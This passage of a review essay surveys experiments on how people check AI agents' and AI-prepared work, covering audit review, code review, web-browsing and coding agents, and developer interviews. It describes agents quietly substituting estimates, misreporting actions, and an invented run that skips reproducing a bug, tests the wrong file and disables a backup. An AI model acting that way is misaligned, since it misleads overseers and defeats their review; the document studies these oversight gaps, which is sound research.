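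Auditors who could write the component memo without restrictions rated the controls as more likely to prevent fraud than the other two groups did, even though that memo sounds the most careful. Agoglia and colleagues attribute this to the mix of evidence. Most features of a company's controls can look good even when fraud is present, so an auditor who goes through them part by part attends to more of the good ones. The form of the memo also affected the judgments of auditors who only reviewed the work.

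An agent that reports on each phase of a bug fix would produce something like a component memo. Most entries would be reassuring, and the disabled backup wouldn't fit under any phase. The experiment measured reviewers' overall judgments about fraud, not which evidence they overlooked, so it can't show whether reviewers of such a report would miss the disabled backup or just consider it less important.

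Preparers also tailor their papers to their reviewers' preferences. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors do this, but the same auditors were less aware of preparers doing it for them. What a preparer leaves out may be hard to recover later. In an experiment reported in *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* (Plumlee, Tuttle and Moeckel, 2002), auditors correctly recognised documented items significantly more often than undocumented ones.

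Audit firms often give staff papers that already contain the previous year's entries. According to *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, these entries act as defaults and make risk assessments less accurate. Regulators worry that auditors miss changes in a client's risks as a result. These defaults come from the page rather than the reader's memory, so a reviewer can't avoid them by reading more carefully.

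### AI-prepared papers

Audit firms are starting to hand the preparer's job to AI agents. In AB magazine's *Audit’s not-so-secret agents* (2026), KPMG's Sebastian Stöckle says the auditor's role is "moving from execution to steering, review and critical assessment". EY's agents could already raise review notes, and the firm planned to add agents later in 2026 that would gather evidence and prepare working papers. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, lists omissions and fabricated information among the typical faults of language models. It also describes a person reviewing an agent's actions or outputs at specific control points. A reviewer who sees only those points depends heavily on what the agent did between them.

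Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* reports that US firms told their regulator that supervisors should review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice that drew on AI-generated content. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors' impressions of a data tool's sophistication could bias their judgments. The bias disappeared when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors were not sensitive enough to signs of a misstatement.

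*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who audit AI systems rather than accounts. An AI tool drafted reports of the problems participants found, and they submitted 150 of the 160 drafts unedited. The median report was 52 words long in the version of the system with AI help and 16 words long in the version without it. One participant admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Some drafts may have needed no changes, so these figures don't measure how many errors participants let through.

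Some planned experiments are closer to working-paper review. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose to test whether automating part of an audit makes auditors less motivated and worsens their judgment in a later task. The registered experiment *AI Framing and Review Behavior* plans to vary how it presents work to finance and personnel professionals, with about 790 people in the final analysis. The comparison could show whether reviewers trust AI-made work too much or too little. To test whether reviewers remember steps that were missing, an experimenter would also have to remove a routine procedure from the working papers and ask the reviewers a day later whether it was there.

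## Code-review experiments: expected patterns, missing code and the order of files

Unlike auditors, who read a record of someone's steps, code reviewers mostly read the finished product. In code review, programmers check a colleague's change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, and the review tool shows the old and new versions of each changed file, usually with the files in alphabetical order. Reviewers comment on particular lines, ask for corrections, and approve the change or turn it down.

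A programmer can check a coding agent's work in the same way, without opening the transcript. In the invented billing run, the reviewer would see a correct edit to `statements.py` and a sensible new test. Neither edit shows that the agent ran the wrong tests, turned off the backup and never reproduced the fault. The review tool wouldn't show `refunds.py`, because the agent never changed it. Code-review experiments therefore can't measure how often people miss deviations in a transcript, but they do show whether programmers notice when something is missing from a familiar kind of material.

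### Programming plans

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) proposed that expert programmers rely on two kinds of stored knowledge. Programming plans are stock fragments of code for common jobs, such as finding the largest number in a list. Rules of discourse are conventions for putting plans together, such as matching a variable's name to its purpose. Plans are much like scripts, but they describe what a program does, whereas the bug-fix script describes what a programmer does.

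In the invented pair below, the first snippet follows the usual plan for finding the largest invoice.

```python
largest = 0
for amount in invoices:
    if amount > largest:
        largest = amount
```

```python
largest = 1000000
for amount in invoices:
    if amount < largest:
        largest = amount
```

The second snippet has the same structure and the same names, but it finds the smallest invoice. An expert who recognises the plan from the loop and the word "largest" may assume both snippets do the same job, while a beginner who doesn't know the plan has to work through each line. Experts should therefore lose some of their advantage over beginners when a program breaks the usual plans. Soloway and Ehrlich tested their account in two studies, and the results supported it.

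Experts can lose their advantage without having a blind spot, though. An expert who finds the second snippet confusing has noticed something odd, and in a review might well ask the author to explain it.

### Missing code

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, distinguish faults of commission, where the programmer wrote something wrong, such as a plus sign instead of a minus, from faults of omission, where the programmer forgot to include something. A fault of omission differs slightly from an omission in a transcript, because an agent can follow every step of the routine and still leave out a line of code.

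Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for 34 faults of both kinds in four small programs. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. One was to read the code, work out what each part did, combine these into an account of the whole program, and compare that with the specification. The other two were forms of testing. The professionals found on average 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing, although most of their experience was with testing. This figure combines both kinds of fault, so it doesn't show that reading is a good way to find missing code. But one of the testing methods has a clear weakness in finding missing code, because its goal was to run every statement in the program, and tests can do that even when a necessary statement is missing.

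Reviewers sometimes assume that missing code is elsewhere in the program. For *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 38 developers reviewed a change that used values without checking whether they were null (empty), which could crash the program. The change contained this fault twice, and some participants saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two. Of the 21 who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the other instance. Without the comment, only 2 of 17 (12%) did, even though they had been told to find as many bugs as possible.

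Some reviewers who missed it said they don't generally check for null values and assume the program won't pass them one. This is probably the closest that code-review experiments come to the filling-in claim, because these reviewers were relying on a check they had never seen. Others said they hadn't considered that this type of value could be null, or that they had concentrated on the program's logic. The comment could have helped all three groups, since it cast doubt on the assumption, supplied the missing knowledge and drew attention to the problem.

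The comment didn't clearly distract people from other faults. Of those who saw it, 67% found an unrelated bug in the same change, compared with 82% of those who didn't see it, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. Another 47 developers reviewed a second change, where the earlier comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for. That comment made no reliable difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments work mainly as reminders of things reviewers would otherwise overlook. A review checklist might serve the same purpose.

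### When a familiar pattern helps

Missing code can also be easy to spot. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each participant saw one of two versions, both of which lacked a check on what users typed in. One version put an employee's ID straight into a database query. An attacker could type in part of a query instead and get the database to run it, a well-known attack called SQL injection. The other version accepted negative quantities, which users could exploit.

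After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a security vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Missing check | Found at first | Found after the warning, among those who had missed it | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a database query | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| Negative quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

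Both faults are omissions, and a similar check would have prevented either, but developers found the SQL injection fault about three times as often as the other. Those who found it explained that SQL injection is common and easy to notice, or that they had come across it before. Here, stored knowledge helped reviewers notice what was missing because they had stored a pattern for the fault.

The explanations for the misses differ too. Most of the developers who found the SQL injection only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to think about security. This suggests that their goal was narrow, like that of the radiologists who missed a breast mass while searching for lung nodules. A narrow goal is a weaker explanation for the negative-quantity fault, because most people missed it even when they knew the code had a vulnerability. They mentioned inattention, a focus on other parts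 of the code and a lack of knowledge. Eight mistook an ordinary bug, also planted, for the vulnerability.

The warning may not fully explain the later discoveries, since no comparison group looked again without one. Many people had missed the ordinary bug in the first review, and nobody found it in the second. Similarly, telling someone to look for security problems in an agent's transcript might help them find the disabled backup but not the wrong test file.

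These experiments don't settle whether reviewers mentally fill in missing code, because nobody asked them, before revealing the faults, whether the code contained the missing check. A reviewer who said yes would have filled it in, while one who had never thought about the check would only have lacked the right question or knowledge.

### The order of files

A fault's position can also matter. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed a change consisting of five short files. The first and last files each contained a fault, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

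One fault was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2. The other was in a list of shipping costs by country. Each country's entry should end with a `break` command, which stops the program from continuing into the next entry. The UK's entry had no `break`, so the program went on to double the cost.

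| Fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues found a reliable effect of position for the discount rule but not for the missing `break`. They suggest that the two faults take different amounts of effort to find. To catch the wrong discount, a reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and compare the two. A reviewer can spot a missing `break` as a gap in a pattern without working out what the code does. One participant who found it reported being "accustomed to looking for break statements on every switch expression" after forgetting them in the past. This explanation is plausible, but each group had about 50 people, so the position effects for the two faults may not really differ.

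By Basili and Selby's definitions, the discount rule is a fault of commission and the missing `break` is a fault of omission. Participants found about half of each overall, so missing code isn't always harder to notice than wrong code. The neighbouring entries probably helped, because each showed what the UK's entry lacked. A transcript can provide similar clues. If an agent runs the tests after each of its first four edits but not after the fifth, a reviewer can compare the fifth edit with the other four. In the invented run, the agent didn't reproduce the fault, a step it needed only once, so the reviewer has no other examples to compare.

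Declining attention and a working memory already full of earlier files both explain why the same fault would be harder to find in the last file, but a script doesn't. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% of them didn't think the position of the discount fault had affected whether they found it.

Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files received fewer comments the later they appeared, even after accounting for how much had changed in each file and whether it contained tests. But the number of comments measures activity. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that activity isn't the same as effectiveness, and examines whether a file's position is related to later bug fixes.

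Transcripts are in chronological order, so the tests usually come near the end. If attention declines over a transcript as it seems to over a set of files, reviewers will look least closely at the steps that should show whether the fix works. Someone who reads backwards from the final report might instead look least closely at the earliest steps.

### Judging what an AI wrote

Researchers have suggested that programmers could review short statements of what a program should do instead of reading all the code an AI writes. One kind of statement is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can tell good assertions from bad ones. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description of its purpose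 and an assertion about its result, and half of the assertions were wrong.

The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. If we count rejected incorrect assertions as hits and rejected correct ones as false alarms (26.1%), d′ is about 0.6. The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. On average, they spent 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted an assertion and 123 seconds when they correctly rejected one.

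One of the examples looks a lot like a broken plan. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI's assertion compares two numbers from the list, `i` and `j`, only if they are not equal (`i != j`). In code like this, `i` and `j` often stand for positions in the list, and the condition stops the program from comparing an item with itself. Here they stand for the numbers themselves, so the assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, which have no distance between them. A programmer who reads the condition in the usual way will think it is right. Only 17.6% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion they saw for this function, though we can't tell how many of the others misread it this way.

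Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer first formed an expectation from the description or comment and then checked it against the code. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example that would make it fail, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. If a line looks plausible on the first pass, they have no reason to look for a counterexample, as in the two-stage account of the Moses illusion.

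Some assertions came with a comment describing them, but these made no reliable difference to accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate when the comment left out part of what the assertion required than when it described the assertion exactly. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment. An agent's commentary could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it described a step correctly but too vaguely.

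The study is only moderate evidence for a script account. Kaufman and colleagues offer two other explanations for why participants did poorly on incorrect assertions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI suggests, or it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't show how much trust in AI contributed. General inexperience is a less likely explanation, because neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

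The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. Programmers reviewing newer models' work should encounter fewer errors, but the search experiments suggest that they may miss a larger share of them because errors are rarer.

### Twice the code, the same share reverted

In everyday work, reviewers also have to keep up with the amount of code AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

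The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

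Reviewers may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully or not reading it at all, so these figures don't show how many errors people missed. They do suggest that workload could explain many misses even without a script. But reviewers didn't entirely neglect AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written drew slightly more human comments than the others.

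Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. A revert happens only if an error gets past review, someone later notices it, and the team undoes the whole change instead of repairing it. The share could therefore stay flat while review got much worse, so the drop doesn't show that reviewers, human or automated, were still catching errors.

| | Before | After |
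|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 200 |
| Containing an error | 10 | 20 |
| Errors caught in review | 5 | 4 |
| Errors noticed later and reverted | 1 | 2 |
| Errors still in the program | 4 | 14 |

The team reverts 1% of pull requests in both periods, even though reviewers catch half of the errors in the first period and only a fifth in the second. If AI made fewer errors than people, the revert rate could also stay flat even if reviewers did nothing useful. Silent defects, which pass the available checks and raise no warning, may never lead to a revert.

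He and colleagues take their figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also looked for bug fixes soon after each merge. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code base, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether a fix concerned the same files. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests in general. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing up old bugs or repairing new ones that review had missed.

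## Experiments with people checking AI agents' work

Researchers have begun to test how well people check AI agents' work, usually showing them some of the agent's steps. Most of these experiments are small, and many used models much less capable than those of late 2026. Still, they record what reviewers miss and the reasons reviewers give for accepting bad work.

### Small errors in web tasks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program whose agent works in a web browser. The program shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

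In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to add a pizza to an online order, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

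In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and used an estimate instead. Only three participants noticed this substitution, which is easy to miss because the estimate looks plausible. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the program flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

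In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. In the failed pizza attempt, the log recorded three items added to the cart but the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

Some participants noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

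The failure rates measure how the participant and the agent performed together, so they overstate how often people overlooked an error. For example, the three people who noticed the estimated price still didn't get the right answer.

### Accepting an answer because the process looks reasonable

Participants had complained that the display was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter summaries, which they made by hand:

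- **A flowchart** of the agent's main actions.
- **A text with citations**, which explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots.
- **A specification**, which listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, ticked those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions it had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the summaries to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also read the full transcript. Each summary had its own three tasks, and the agent, running on GPT-4o, had got two of the three wrong.

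| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the flowchart may have been paired with the hardest ones. People with the flowchart also accepted more of the right answers than people with citations. If we count every failure to accept a right answer as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.1 for the flowchart and 1.0 for citations. The flowchart may therefore have made people more willing to accept an answer, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

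Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Another thought it logical that the agent had started by visiting the website and its staff directory. Four participants cited the supporting evidence displayed, and two had missed important information.

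Participants also used the agent's process to catch errors. One correctly rejected an answer because the agent had skipped the step of reading a review to see whether the reviewer had a child. Another said they would double-check if the agent took a different path from their own. Comparing the agent's steps with one's own routine seems to work well enough when steps are wrong or missing, but less well when the agent takes the right steps and carries one out badly. In the invented run, for example, the agent ran tests at step 8 but chose the wrong file.

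### More confidence without more detection

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full transcript. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. All the answers came from an agent running on GPT-5, and half were wrong.

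Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages for each type of verdict imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from right answers. Participants rejected two of these with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

Their confidence did rise with the new display. On a seven-point scale, people who missed an error rated their confidence at 3.64 on average with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. Those who caught an error rated theirs at 3.54 and 4.23. So with either display, a person's confidence didn't help show whether they had caught the error. People who caught an error were faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

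The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so if the transcript wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. In the invented run, such a display might show a tick beside "tests pass", and a reviewer could confirm that fourteen tests had passed without asking which tests they were.

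### Where checking stops

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where reviews fail. The experiment gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each, and a coding agent wrote one function for each task. Two functions were correct, two failed the checks provided, and two passed them despite a silent defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

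Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Cases that stopped there, with the defect unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required checks | 71 | 6 |
| Did some further checking | 65 | 23 |
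| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 4 |
| Fixed it | 26 | – |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages, which brings the total to 28.

In one task, the agent wrote a function to total each member's charges, but the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the bug. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

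In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never examined a risk specific to the task. They mostly reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. One participant said of the test cases and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". These reviewers may have been following their own script, in which checking means running the tests and seeing them pass. This routine could cause misses regardless of what the reviewer expects the agent to do.

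Five of the failures look more like the Moses illusion. In each, the participant had output on the screen that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

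People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants caught one of the two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because those who generally rated themselves highly weren't reliably more thorough.

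### After a failure

Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three and saw their results after the first round. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They went beyond the required checks about equally often in both rounds, but they recognized the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first. They seem to have chosen their checks better and read the results more carefully. Some of the improvement may come from practice, but one participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap. Average confidence hardly changed between rounds.

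Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure also prompted participants to check more closely, but that one success was enough to undo this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose code had failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect.

That explanation is open to doubt, partly because the 11 cases came from only six participants. If the benefit of the failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about the overall average of 39%, but it dropped to 9%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for this. Participants fixed about as many silent defects before a visible failure as after one, so any benefit was either short-lived or small.

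The rarity of defects probably doesn't explain most of these misses. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third contained an obvious one, a much higher rate than most reviewers would see at work.

### Watching the agent as it works

The reviewers in the later Magentic-UI studies saw only finished runs. A person who watches the agent as it works might notice different things, because they may see it skip a step.

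Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites with dark patterns, which are manipulative designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on their own and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause the video, and they signalled approval by letting it continue or disagreement by skipping it.

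People supervising Operator avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. But much of this improvement was due to Operator itself, which had avoided 11 of the 16 in an earlier test without a supervisor. It had stopped to ask the user about the other five, so those five are a better test of the supervisors.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
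|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it. Otherwise, they tended to accept its choices until it did something unexpected. For example, they stepped in when Operator didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. They noticed this omission without anyone pointing it out, which counts against the claim that people fill in missing steps, at least when they can see the agent's actions on video. A written transcript might record only that the agent opened the page and clicked "accept", which would make the same omission much harder to see.

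Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." These people overlooked parts of the page that the agent hadn't used, whether or not those parts fitted any script.

Other studies also suggest that the hard part is recognizing when to step in. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee agents on live websites using four strategies. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often problematic actions occurred than on people's ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer of these actions, but the gains were weaker once an action had visibly gone wrong. Interviews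 suggested that people intervened when they could tell that their judgment was needed.

Plans can mislead people too. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People who took part in the planning and execution could improve results by repairing faulty plans and fixing errors. But taking part didn't make their trust match the quality of the outcome. The researchers suggest that plausible plans led people to trust an agent that was wrong.

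A smaller study, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, had more encouraging results. In it, 16 people compared an ordinary agent with one that let them intervene at each step. The researchers report that participants caught errors that a review afterwards would have missed. Approving hundreds of tool calls this way, though, would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

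### Did reviewers fill in missing steps?

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well people remember an agent's work. Twenty regular users of AI agents watched replays of agents doing office tasks, such as screening job applicants and sorting customer reviews. They judged whether each task had succeeded and then described the agent's main steps. In half of the 46 sessions, they had only a chat window with a checklist of the agent's progress and its final output. In the other half, they also had a graph of the steps and could inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

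Participants rarely described steps that hadn't happened. On average, 95% of the steps they listed were real when they used the chat window, and 98% when they used the graph. They left out real steps more often, naming 78% of them with the chat window and 94% with the graph. In Bower and colleagues' recall experiment, by contrast, 19% of the actions people recalled from a single story were script steps that weren't in it.

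This is some evidence against the filling-in claim, but the studies aren't closely comparable. Bower and colleagues' readers had more to fill in and were tested after a delay, whereas these participants described the steps soon after the replay. An average like this also hardly changes when someone invents a single step, even an important one.

Two of the four tasks involved something missing, with very different results. In one, the agent should have saved non-fiction books to a third sheet of a spreadsheet, but the prompt didn't mention this. Four of the six people using the chat window noticed the omission, as did all five using the graph. One person using the graph said "There should be a third branch". People could notice the omission because the task description led them to expect three sheets, and there were only two.

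In the other task, the agent had to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but then added all the incoming ones, including those already in the spreadsheet. None of the five people with the chat window noticed, and only two of the six with the graph did. This result fits the filling-in claim better. Like Abbott and colleagues' readers, a person who saw the agent read the old reviews could easily infer the larger step of comparing them with the new ones. But Wu and colleagues say the error was hard to detect from the output and left only a subtle sign in the graph, which would explain the misses even if nobody made that inference.

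Participants correctly judged that the task had failed in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat window (30%) and 15 of 23 with the graph (65%). Every task contained an error, so a participant who judged every task a failure would have scored perfectly. The graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed.

Participants who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant saw three applications in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed that the agent had done its job. Participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may also have been better at the task in other ways.

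### Is a "reasonable process" a script?

The most direct support for a script account in these experiments comes from the participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. At least one explicitly compared the agent's process with what they would have done. Their explanations suggest that an error can go unnoticed if the steps around it look normal, much as a wrong name does in the Moses questions.

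However, people's explanations are weak evidence of what caused their verdicts. Participants chose an answer first and then explained it in writing. Someone who had barely looked, or who trusted the agent, could also have written that the process seemed logical. Participants gave the same reason for accepting right answers. In the third Magentic-UI study, four people cited a reasonable plan when their verdict was right, and two did when it was wrong.

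To show that a script is responsible for missed errors, an experimenter would have to put equally serious errors in steps that fit the usual routine to different degrees. None of these studies did that. The flowchart and the specification changed how people saw a run but not how well its errors fitted the routine. The four errors in Wu and colleagues' tasks differed in many ways at once.

The closest approach is to look back at the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted and ask which of them resembled ordinary code.

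| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the reading listed first, not the latest one | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
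| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

The last four defects all resemble common programming habits. Programmers often remove duplicates by keeping the first one, or by skipping anyone who has already appeared. Many textbook exercises merge time ranges that touch. People missed these defects more often, as a script account would predict.

But patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the results. Most people know what a refund should do to a bill, so participants may have been more likely to think of testing for that defect, whatever the code looked like. The waiting-list and machine-status defects are nearly the same mistake, yet participants fixed 45% of one and 33% of the other. With about a dozen people per task, differences of that size mean little.

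Researchers have varied the size of errors, which is different from varying how well they fit a routine. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked ratings of teaching videos by a panel of three AI agents, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, for a d′ of about 1.1. They rarely changed their own ratings even when they disagreed with the AI, so here too, noticing a problem often didn't lead to acting on it.

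People reviewing open-ended work may disagree about what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses by AI agents contained major errors of method. Three reviewers judged each analysis without knowing that an AI had produced it. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one reviewer passes an analysis that another rejects, the first may have missed an error or may have a different view of what is acceptable.

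## Field data: how developers review agents, and what agents' reports leave out

Participants in the experiments had instructions and time to check an agent's work, but developers on the job decide for themselves how much to read. In interviews, developers say what they read, and session logs show how much they could have learned from the agent's final report.

### How developers say they review

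For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly for their jobs, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Before the agent started, many wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it or split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work. Some glanced at the log or waited for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

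The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, where they took four shortcuts:

1. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
2. They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
3. They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes, and expected problems to show.
4. They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work.

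The first shortcut matters most here. One developer looked only at the plan and the result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between." In the invented billing run, the plan would probably have followed the usual routine, so a developer who relied on it would believe that the agent had reproduced the fault. The filling-in claim predicts the same false belief, but here it would come from a document instead of the developer's memory. The developer would also see nothing in the plan that gave a reason to ask about the backup.

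The other shortcuts have similar weaknesses. Someone who trusts passed tests will accept step 8, where the agent ran the wrong test file. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar, but two agents can make the same mistake. Another developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

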